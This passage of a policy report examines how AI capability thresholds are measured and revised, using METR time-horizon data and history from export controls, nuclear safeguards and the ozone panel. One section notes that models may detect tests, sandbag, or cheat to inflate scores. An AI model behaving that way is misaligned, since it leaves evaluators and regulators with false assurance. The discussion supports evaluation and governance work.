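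The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

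The figures are inconclusive because the range includes 2 and the baseline differs slightly from the policy's, which is the fastest pace over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone can be read as showing one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, and that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

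Staff reports add another number. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that its internal models make them about twelve times as productive. That sounds incompatible with a mere doubling of progress, but Cotra explains how both could be true, and Anthropic's own example is enough to show the arithmetic:

1. Progress at double the normal rate means an 81-fold gain in a year.
2. Compute still grows only threefold, so better methods must supply the remaining 27-fold gain. That is three normal years of improvement in one.
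3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips available for experiments don't change, tripling the output takes nine times the work.

Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first. The agreement with the staff's estimate is encouraging but weak evidence, since the staff's number is a guess by the people involved and the other comes from a very simple model.

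Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also cautioned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### METR's time horizon

METR is better known for a public measure that applies to any developer's model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the "50%-task-completion time horizon". It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon doesn't show how long a model itself can work.

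METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt software tasks. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement.
2. METR tries out the model on a small practice set to find the tools and settings that suit it.
3. The model attempts each task in the main set six times.
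4. Reviewers check for cheating and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which predicted success is 50%.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs for the task, h the model's time horizon, and b a measure of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is ten hours and b is 0.6, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 17 seconds or less.

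The 50% rule is convenient because it needs the fewest tasks, but it suits some dangers better than others. A model that fails half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can retry, but it would not be for a company that wanted to replace its researchers.

Estimates for the best models have been very uncertain. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set its threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had crossed it. Only 31 of the test's 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

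METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

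Capabilities are getting harder to measure partly because the remaining gaps lie in work that no program can score. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and the newest models' evaluation designs were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings depend on who sets the bar, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

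Measuring how long people take on long tasks also requires a lot of skilled work. Three doublings would raise a 12-hour horizon to 96 hours. Timing two people on each of fifty 96-hour tasks would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work by one specialist.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change each horizon by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster can work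 with a reliable trend, but an inspector deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold has to rely on that model's individual figure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the chart reveals little about real work. At an 80% success rate, he reports, estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found on its own staff's tasks and 41 times Google's. METR has long warned that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. The gap is a reason to test for a danger threshold with tasks that resemble the threat scenario.

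### Why a low score proves little

A good score is fairly strong evidence that a model has a capability, provided the model didn't cheat. A poor score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because testers may have failed to bring the capability out.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. Once a model passes nearly every task, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability, and small choices in the analysis affect the estimate more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake early that year, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

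A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A model may also perform below its ability without saying so, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases a dangerous model can get a reassuring score, and repeating the test on more copies of the model won't reveal the problem.

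Testers have had some success in checking whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was probably not doing so, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can make a score too high. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in the results. But the method depends on readable reasoning and honest answers from the company, and METR expected extending it to more capable models to take considerable work.

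### What a shared technical body could add

A standing technical body could keep a set of tests secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model on them, either deliberately or because they have leaked into its training data. METR already keeps some tasks private. However, secrecy also hides faulty questions, so the body would need a second group of experts to check the tests, and it could publish old sets once it stopped using them.

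A standing technical body could also set a minimum standard of elicitation, covering the tools a model gets, the number of attempts, the amount of computing power and the removal of refusals. Anthropic once required its testers to use 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation, but dropped this rule because specific methods "may become outdated". That is a good reason to keep such details out of a document that a company's board must approve, but it matters less if a permanent body can revise them. The standard should also allow enough time for thorough testing. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and it changed the interval to six months.

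Separate laboratories could repeat the most important tests. If three of them each had a random error of six points, their average would have an error of about 3.5. Disagreements between their results would also show where the instructions were too loose, as in the government institutes' joint tests. But if every laboratory used the same flawed tasks, averaging would not remove the error they shared, as with the American estimates of Soviet explosions.

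Most useful of all would be a rule for inconclusive results, written before anyone knows which company it will affect. It might look like this:

| Where the range of results lies | What happens |
|---|---|
| Entirely below the cut-off | No new duty until the next test |
| On both sides of the cut-off | Limited release, a second laboratory's test and a 60-day deadline |
| Entirely above the cut-off | The full duty applies |
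| Still on both sides after the deadline | The full duty applies until better evidence arrives |

Under this rule, Anthropic's duties in November would have been clear despite the inconclusive measurement. The range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the cut-off of 2, so the interim duties would have applied at once. The parties could make the last row less strict, but without a last row a developer could avoid the full duty by never improving the test.

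### Whether immature tests can support binding duties

Many developers would object that the science of measuring capabilities is too young to support binding numerical cut-offs. Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It would rather require developers to make a "strong argument" for safety, though it admits that companies may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. The record supports much of this objection. A cut-off based on METR's tasks in early 2026 would have relied on a test that became unreliable within months.

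A duty can begin when a developer fails to rule out danger, even if no one has proved that the danger exists. Companies have already used this approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let a model keep the company's ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That wording is vague, but it meant that uncertainty about a model's capabilities counted against release.

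After the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, outside experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's model had reached the Critical level of the company's cyber threshold (Fortune, 2026). One thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of software flaw than the model had exploited. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack didn't qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. With a more recent model, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion that did not depend on settling exactly which flaw counts.

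This approach also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. If the duty begins when the developer can't rule danger out, a weak test delays the product, whereas a weak test would help the developer if the duty required proof of danger.

It has a serious weakness, however, because no test can rule out a capability with certainty. Read strictly, it would apply the duty to every model. A technical body would have to say how much doubt is acceptable, which again requires a number, though this one would measure the strength of the evidence rather than the model's ability. Lighter duties could begin at a low level of doubt and heavier ones at a higher level. Anthropic's policy leaves room for this, suggesting it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds with lighter requirements.

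A developer must also specify what a test result will require it to do before the result arrives. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. But when the company rewrote the framework in 2025, it had not yet specified those safeguards, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

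## Updating thresholds as the technology changes

Even a precise threshold with a good test goes out of date as the technology improves. Governments have dealt with this problem longest in export controls on computers. For decades the United States and its allies have required licences to export the fastest machines, which weapons designers can use to simulate nuclear explosions. These governments have repeatedly had to decide which machines count as fast.

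### The computer export limit up to 2006

In the 1990s governments rated computers by composite theoretical performance, an estimate of how much work a machine could do if every part ran at full speed. They measured it in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export computers above the limit to many destinations (US Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006; Federal Register, 2000).

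| Period | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1998 | 260 | |
| From 1998 | 2,000 | 7.7 times |
| From March 2000 | 6,500 | 3.3 times |
| By early 2006 | 190,000 | 29 times |

The limit rose about 730-fold in eight years, doubling roughly every ten months. Chips were not improving quite that fast, so some of the rise was probably the limit catching up with them.

In July 1999 the Clinton administration committed to reviewing its export controls on computers every six months, but a separate law delayed some of the resulting changes. The law required American exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed to a group of countries that included China and Russia. To raise that threshold, the president had to report to Congress and then wait 180 days. The report on one increase went to Congress on 16 February 2000, so the new threshold could not apply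 until 14 August. Officials planned to finish their next review by April, four months before that increase could take effect. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

Officials also had to find every place in the regulations where a limit appeared. One clause exempted computers rated at 500 MTOPS or less from a rule on notifying Congress. Once the licensing limit rose to 2,000, no computer that needed a licence was slow enough to qualify, so the exemption had no effect. It stayed in the regulations until 2006 because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it. Congress had already used a simple remedy elsewhere in 1999, when it tied the level at which exporters had to file follow-up reports to the level at which they had to give notice, so the two would move together.

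### Why governments replaced the measure

By the early 2000s, raising the limit was no longer enough, because the measure itself ranked computers badly. It gave a cluster of cheap, widely sold processors the same rating as a specially built supercomputer that mattered far more for national security. It also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had begun to perform in bulk for video and sound. Scientific work needs longer, more precise numbers, so a cluster rated at 200,000 MTOPS, just above the last limit, might have done that work at only half its rated speed.

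Alternatives had been under discussion since 1999. The simplest counted a computer's processors, while more elaborate ones measured the speed of its memory or of the links between processors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, all of them either raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to disclose even more confidential data.

The US Departments of Defense and Energy finally assessed the problem in 2004. A proposed limit went to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, in April 2005, and its 40 members agreed to the new formula and limit that December. Finding a workable measure took about five years, and negotiating it took eight months. This account comes from the US government and may leave out disputes between departments, but it suggests that the technical work can take longer than the negotiation. A standing technical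 body could have begun that work before the old measure failed.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. It gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and so suit many scientific problems. The formula is:

APP = (W1 × R1) + (W2 × R2) + … + (Wn × Rn)

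R is a processor's peak speed, the number of 64-bit operations it can perform per clock cycle multiplied by its cycles per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The first limit was 0.75 WT.

| Computer | Processors | Peak speed of each | Total peak speed | Weight | APP | Licence needed? |
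|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 10 billion a second | 1 trillion a second | 0.3 | 0.3 WT | No |
| Vector | 50 | 20 billion a second | 1 trillion a second | 0.9 | 0.9 WT | Yes |

An ordinary machine could reach 2.5 trillion operations a second before it needed a licence, three times as many as a vector machine.

The Bureau called the weight of 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how ordinary machines performed compared with vector ones, but the definition of a vector processor is exact. Among other requirements, the chip must have at least eight registers (small stores for data), each able to hold at least 64 numbers. A chip whose registers held 63 would get a third of the rating. The cutoff is arbitrary, but everyone who applies the formula to the same machine gets the same answer.

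The limit of 0.75 WT also reflected what buyers could get elsewhere. Clusters in China, built from ordinary parts, already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, and officials saw little point in restricting such machines. The Bureau expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by about 90%, although this meant only six fewer in six months.

Officials also had to convert several lower limits to the new unit. For each, they found a chip whose old rating matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. The lowest, 6 MTOPS, was about the speed of a 1985 Intel 386 chip and became 0.00001 WT. A technical body that retires an AI test could similarly run some well-known models on both the old and new tests. It should use several models because the two tests may not rank them in the same order.

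### Increases since 2006

Governments raised the APP limit seven times between 2006 and 2023. The official rules kept using the measure throughout, though some accounts say it disappeared in 2007. The Wassenaar members agree on changes each December, and each member then writes them into its own law.

| Agreed | In force in the United States | Old limit (WT) | New limit (WT) | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
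| December 2009 | 2011 | 0.75 | 1.5 | At least 14 |
| December 2011 | July 2012 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
| December 2013 | August 2014 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| December 2015 | September 2016 | 8 | 12.5 | 9 |
| December 2016 | September 2017 | 12.5 | 16 | 9 |
| December 2017 | Late 2018 | 16 | 29 | At least 10 |
| December 2021 | March 2023 | 29 | 70 | 15 |

The reasons for raising the limit were mostly commercial. Two leading manufacturers had announced processors with eight cores, each a complete calculating unit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) expected them to spread quickly. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014), the Bureau said the limit rose again because processors had gained more cores and each core could do more 64-bit work. The Bureau (2016) then raised the limit to 12.5 WT, and WorldECR (2017), a trade journal, reported the rise to 16 WT.

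At the time of the latest increase, large servers were approaching 29 WT, and banks and health services wanted more of them. The members chose 70 WT to leave "sufficient margin for a few years' growth", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The United States then took 15 months to apply the new limit, which used up part of that margin. The 2009 increase was also delayed. The president did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, according to the bureau.

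Over 17 years the limit rose 93-fold, doubling about every two and a half years, which kept it above the machines that companies were buying for everyday work. Governments raised it because they could no longer control those machines, or no longer thought it worth the trouble, not because a computer of a given speed had become less useful to a weapons designer.

They also kept the number the same but changed what the limit covered. From 2012, exporters had to count any accelerators on the same chip as the main processors, which raised some ratings. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) applied a Wassenaar decision to stop adding up processors that did not share memory. For example, 1,000 computers rated at 5 WT each and joined by special hardware would have scored 5,000 WT before the change, but afterwards each computer was rated separately.

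A threshold sometimes has to change because the test has changed. When governments adopted a newer international standard for measuring the accuracy of machine tools, they changed one limit from 6 to 4.5 micrometres to match it. For another type of tool, no such standard existed, and they dropped the control (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2017).

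The decision to ignore short numbers was sensible in 2006 but suited AI badly. Developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the APP formula gives a speed of zero to any chip that can't handle 64-bit numbers. When the United States restricted China's access to AI chips in October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote separate controls for those chips.

Those controls covered chips that exceeded both a processing limit and a data-transfer limit of 600 gigabytes a second. A company could therefore keep selling nearly the same chip by lowering only its transfer speed. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the transfer speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The Bureau dropped the transfer test a year later.

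### Updating by consensus after 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its lists only by consensus, so any of its 42 members can block a change. Adding new technologies has become harder since Russia, a member, began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions, although small updates still passed.

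A growing number of states responded by adopting the blocked controls in their own laws. In September 2025 the European Commission for the first time added items to the EU's list without going through the usual Wassenaar process, according to Stratfor's *EU* (2025). A year later it added certain advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment. That update combined decisions by Wassenaar and two other export control groups with further commitments that EU countries had accepted, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

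The experts have kept working in the meantime, and in December 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement said that its experts were still in contact with their counterparts in the groups that control missile technology and nuclear supplies. This helps explain how states could adopt the blocked items on their own. They had already discussed the technical wording together, and individual members could use it even though Russia's veto could stop the group from adopting it.

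A deadlock leaves new technologies off the control list, which makes the list too lax. It also freezes the speed limits already on the list, so as computers improve, the limits eventually cover ordinary servers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members agreed on the limit of 70 weighted teraflops (WT) two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. Had they waited another year, Russia could have delayed an increase that Western manufacturers wanted.

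### The significant quantity of nuclear material

Some thresholds stay the same for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity". Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope bomb makers need. Both figures date from the 1970s.

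Critics think the International Atomic Energy Agency's thresholds for nuclear material are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Cochran and Paine (1995) estimated in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* that a highly skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kilogram. They were writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and wanted the agency to cut its thresholds to about one-eighth of their existing values.

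According to the agency's glossary, the figures allow for material lost in processing and manufacture. A state that needed 6 kilograms of plutonium in the finished bomb and lost a quarter of its material in production would have to divert 8 kilograms. This is a fair defence of the figure for a first, simple bomb, but a weaker one for an advanced design.

A lower figure would also cost more to enforce, because the agency bases its inspection goals on it. In a large plant, the extra effort might achieve little. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements have a 1% error, inspectors cannot be sure about roughly 80 kilograms a year. That is already ten significant quantities under the present figure and would be 80 under the critics' figure.

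The IAEA has been able to keep its plutonium figure unchanged because the amount needed for an explosion depends largely on physics. Bomb designs improve, but not every few months. The debate is therefore about whether the figure was right when it was set. A compute threshold, by contrast, can be wrong three years after legislators choose it, even if it was right at the time.

### How the EU's compute threshold has aged

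The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP now covers far more models than it did at first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that GPT-4 was the first model to cross it, in March 2023, and that more than 30 had done so by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that dozens more were about to cross. An exact count is impossible because many developers don't publish how much compute they use for training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the threshold by the end of 2028.

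The threshold also misses models that it would once have caught, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The 95% range ran from five to 14 months. If the parties want a threshold to keep catching models of the same capability, it has to fall at the same rate:

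T(t) = T0 / k^t

T0 is the original threshold, t the number of years since, and k the factor by which the compute needed for the same capability falls each year. A halving time of eight months gives a k of about 2.8, close to the threefold yearly gain that Anthropic uses in its example of normal progress. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would move like this:

| Halving time | k | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
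|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 5.5 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how well they would help someone build a weapon, so the k for a particular danger could be higher or lower.

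Compute spent after the main training run widens the gap. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or having it check its own answers. Most improved results on the relevant test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore match one trained with 2 × 10^25 on some tasks. The EU's count also leaves out the compute that customers use when they let a finished model reason for longer.

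Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. France and Germany's request for a higher one makes sense if the purpose is to single out the leading models, since 10^25 FLOP is no longer exceptional. If the purpose is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold should fall. Export officials rarely faced this choice, because once a computer became too common to control, trying to restrict it was futile. A technical body for AI cannot sensibly update a compute threshold until the parties tell it which purpose the threshold serves.

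### How much changes between reviews

Capability thresholds can go out of date even faster. METR's update of November 2026 put the doubling time of its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, at about 3.6 months. At that rate a year contains 3.3 doublings, and models advance about tenfold between yearly reviews:

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

Over four years, the growth is about ten-thousandfold. For comparison, METR found a slower rate for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months.

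| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, as when the US adopted APP in 2006 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 months, a yearly review | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 15 months, as for the 70 WT limit | 18 times | 4.4 times |
| 600 days, as for the Novichok listing | 45 times | 7 times |
| 4 years | 10,300 times | 116 times |

A body that reviews its threshold once a year needs a wide margin. If it wants a duty to begin before models can complete 100-hour tasks, it has to set the threshold at about 10 hours.

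These figures describe the length of tasks, and a task ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous. No one can be confident that the trend will last, either. If task length grew ten-thousandfold from 12 hours, the tasks would take a person 60 years of full-time work, and no tester could time people on them. The body would have to replace the test well before then, just as governments had to replace MTOPS.

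### Rules for updating a threshold

Parties can decide in advance when and how a threshold will change. Each of the main ways of doing so can go wrong.

| Update rule | How someone could game it | Likely drift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reviews | Release a model just before a review, or drag the review out | Towards laxity as models improve between reviews |
| Expiry dates | Block a replacement until the threshold lapses | Towards laxity if nothing replaces it, or overreach if a stricter default does |
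| Relative thresholds | Train a larger model, which raises the line for everyone else | Towards laxity while the leaders race ahead, or overreach if progress stalls |
| Event triggers | Avoid the test that would reveal the event | Towards laxity if developers hold the evidence |
| Automatic indexing | Keep efficient methods secret, so that official estimates of k are too low | Either way, depending on the error in k |

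Reviews on a fixed schedule at least ensure that someone reconsiders the threshold. Reviews every three or four months would roughly keep pace with METR's measure, but Anthropic's experience with testing every three months suggests that they would be rushed. The American six-monthly reviews show that a quick review achieves little if its result takes effect only half a year later.

An expiry date is meant to force a decision, but it may not. The US law behind the computer controls, the Export Administration Act, expired in August 1994 and, after Congress had revived it, again in August 2001. Both times the president used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force and renewed them every year, so the lapses did not make Congress rethink the controls. For an AI threshold, the default that applies after expiry matters more than the expiry date. Developers have a reason to want the review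 finished on time if a stricter threshold takes over, but a reason to delay it if no threshold does.

A relative threshold moves with the leading models. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028, which would keep a small inspection team's workload steady. But suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If a rival then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and a model trained with 10^26 is no longer covered. The same can happen under the Seoul pledge's definition of frontier AI. A relative threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but it is a poor test of safety.

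An event trigger starts a review when something specific happens. American export controls have one for foreign availability. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to export a type of chip-etching equipment after finding that China already had equivalent machines. That December the Wassenaar members removed the equipment from their control list. The trigger worked quickly, but it could only loosen the rules. A similar trigger in AI would let one developer's reckless release justify everyone else's. The clause in OpenAI's framework about rivals that have already released a dangerous model carries this risk.

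A safer rule would require the technical body to consider lowering the compute threshold as soon as a model trained with far less compute passed a test for a dangerous capability. Outside testers would need the right to start this review, because a developer could otherwise prevent it by never running the test.

Automatic indexing applies a formula such as T0 / k^t without waiting for anyone to meet, but the effect of any error in k grows every year. After four years, the slowest and fastest estimates of k give thresholds that differ by a factor of about 70. Even the central estimate would lower the EU's threshold for systemic risk to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, barely above the 10^23 that the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Nearly every general-purpose model would then count as posing a systemic risk, including many that small companies and universities train.

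The parties could limit the damage by letting the formula run for only a year at a time. Each year the technical body would re-estimate k from the smallest models that had recently passed a fixed set of capability tests, and publish its reasons. The tuna commission's quota formula works similarly. Developers would still know more than the body about their own unpublished methods, so the estimate would probably be too low and the threshold would fall too slowly. That error would be easier to correct after one year than after four.

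## Choosing members and handling conflicts of interest

A body that revises AI thresholds every year needs members who know how developers currently train and test their models. Most people with that knowledge work for the developers, and many others own shares in them, receive grants from them or hope to join them. The best-informed members of a panel may therefore also have the most to gain from a particular answer.

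Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of shares in a developer, and a stricter threshold would delay the developer's next model and cut its share price by 5%. Voting for that threshold could cost the researcher $100,000. But if the panel excludes the researcher, it may have nobody left who knows how much performance the developer's own testers get out of its models.

### How the ozone panel chooses its members

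The Montreal Protocol's technology panel, which advises governments on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, has detailed rules for handling conflicts of interest. The parties adopted the current version in 2012, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*.

The panel has about 18 to 22 members. Governments nominate them, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for renewable terms of up to four years. About half should come from developing countries. At least once a year, the panel updates a public table of the expertise it has and the expertise it needs, so that governments know whom to nominate.

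Members serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from governments, employers or anyone else. Nobody who currently represents a party can join. Governments still have some influence over membership, because the panel's co-chairs can suggest candidates but cannot appoint anyone whose own government declines to nominate them.

The work is voluntary and takes a lot of time, which probably favours people whose employers will support them. The rules of the Ozone Secretariat therefore require members to disclose who pays for their participation. They must also declare their other interests every year and report any material change within 30 days. The declaration covers partners and dependants as well, and includes:

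- patents on a substance or technology that the panel is considering
- shares or bonds in an affected company, except through general mutual funds
- jobs, consultancies and directorships, whether paid or unpaid
- important advice to a government about the protocol
- grants or paid research on ozone-depleting chemicals or their substitutes

A member may withhold details to protect national security, a court case, future patent rights or confidential information. The member must say that they have left something out and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. This rule would be useful for AI, where researchers often sign confidentiality agreements with developers. A researcher who could not reveal a contract could still join the panel, but could not help set a threshold that the contract might affect.

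### When an ozone expert must step aside

Under the ozone rules, a member has a conflict of interest if a reasonable person would think that a current interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage, or appears to do either. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, the parties called it essential to avoid "even the appearance of any conflict".

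Strong opinions don't count as a conflict, because the panel is supposed to include people who disagree. Past interests don't count either if they can no longer affect a member's work. A member who has applied for a job at an affected company has a conflict, but one who might apply someday does not.

Recusal, which excludes a member from work where they have a conflict of interest, is meant to be a last resort. The member and the co-chairs first try to settle the matter between themselves. They can consult three officers of the parties' meetings, and the panel can ask for an outside mediator. If these steps fail, the panel can recuse the member by a three-fourths vote of the other members.

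On a panel of 20, that means 15 of the other 19 members, so five allies can block a conflicted colleague's recusal. Dismissing a member from the panel takes only two-thirds, or 14 of 20. The high threshold for recusal protects dissenters from a majority that might use the conflict rules to silence them. But it would work badly on an AI panel with a sizeable industry group. If six of the 20 members had ties to developers and always supported one another, the other 14 could never recuse any of them.

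A panel can still use a recused member's knowledge. It can bar someone from a decision but let them join the discussion, and even a fully recused member may answer colleagues' questions.

### Engineers who helped to replace solvents and halons

People from industry contributed a great deal to the ozone panel's best-known successes, which came before the 2012 rules. In the late 1980s, electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and many engineers thought it would be very hard to replace. The experts who studied solvents for the parties included engineers from AT&T and Northern Telecom, which used CFC-113 in their factories. Companies like these tried cleaners based on water or citrus oils, and found ways to solder boards that left too little residue to need cleaning. Their engineers could tell governments from experience which substitutes worked.

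Fire-protection specialists did something similar for halons. They knew that much of the gas escaped in tests, training and accidental discharges rather than in fighting fires, and that users could recycle gas from old equipment. In 1992 the parties agreed to end new halon production in industrialised countries by 1994, two years before the deadline for CFCs. Some governments asked for exemptions for 1994, but the parties granted none because the experts had concluded that existing stocks would be enough.

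Most of these engineers worked for companies that used the chemicals rather than made them. A user could save money if a substitute was cheap, so its engineers had less reason to defend the old product. The nearest equivalents in AI are banks, hospitals and security firms that buy models. Their staff could tell a panel a lot about how models behave in practice, but little about unpublished training methods.

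### Methyl bromide and the growers

Methyl bromide caused much more trouble. Growers used it to kill soil pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Industrialised countries had to stop using it by 2005, except where no technically and economically feasible alternative existed. A specialist committee assessed each request for an exemption. Some of its members had ties to growers or fumigation companies, and critics argued that this made the committee too willing to believe that alternatives would fail.

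For 2005 the United States requested about 9,900 tonnes, or 39% of its 1991 consumption. In March 2004 the parties approved about 8,900 tonnes, 90% of the request. At the same meeting they ordered a review of the committee's working procedures.

The approval rate alone can't show whether the committee was biased. It would be high if the committee was lenient, but also if the requests were well founded or a powerful government applied pressure. The experience of other growers is more informative. EU countries, including the large strawberry producers Spain and Italy, stopped using these exemptions after 2008, while California's strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016. That suggests alternatives were available earlier than the Californians had claimed. However, California restricted how much of a leading substitute growers could use in any one area, so they may have had fewer options.

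The American exemption shrank to about 235 tonnes by 2016, less than 1% of 1991 consumption. If the growers' allies on the committee influenced the outcome, they only slowed the phase-out.

Like the growers, AI developers would lose money from a strict limit. The solvent engineers' record therefore supports putting developers' staff on an AI panel less strongly than it first appears to.

### The 2016 review of glyphosate

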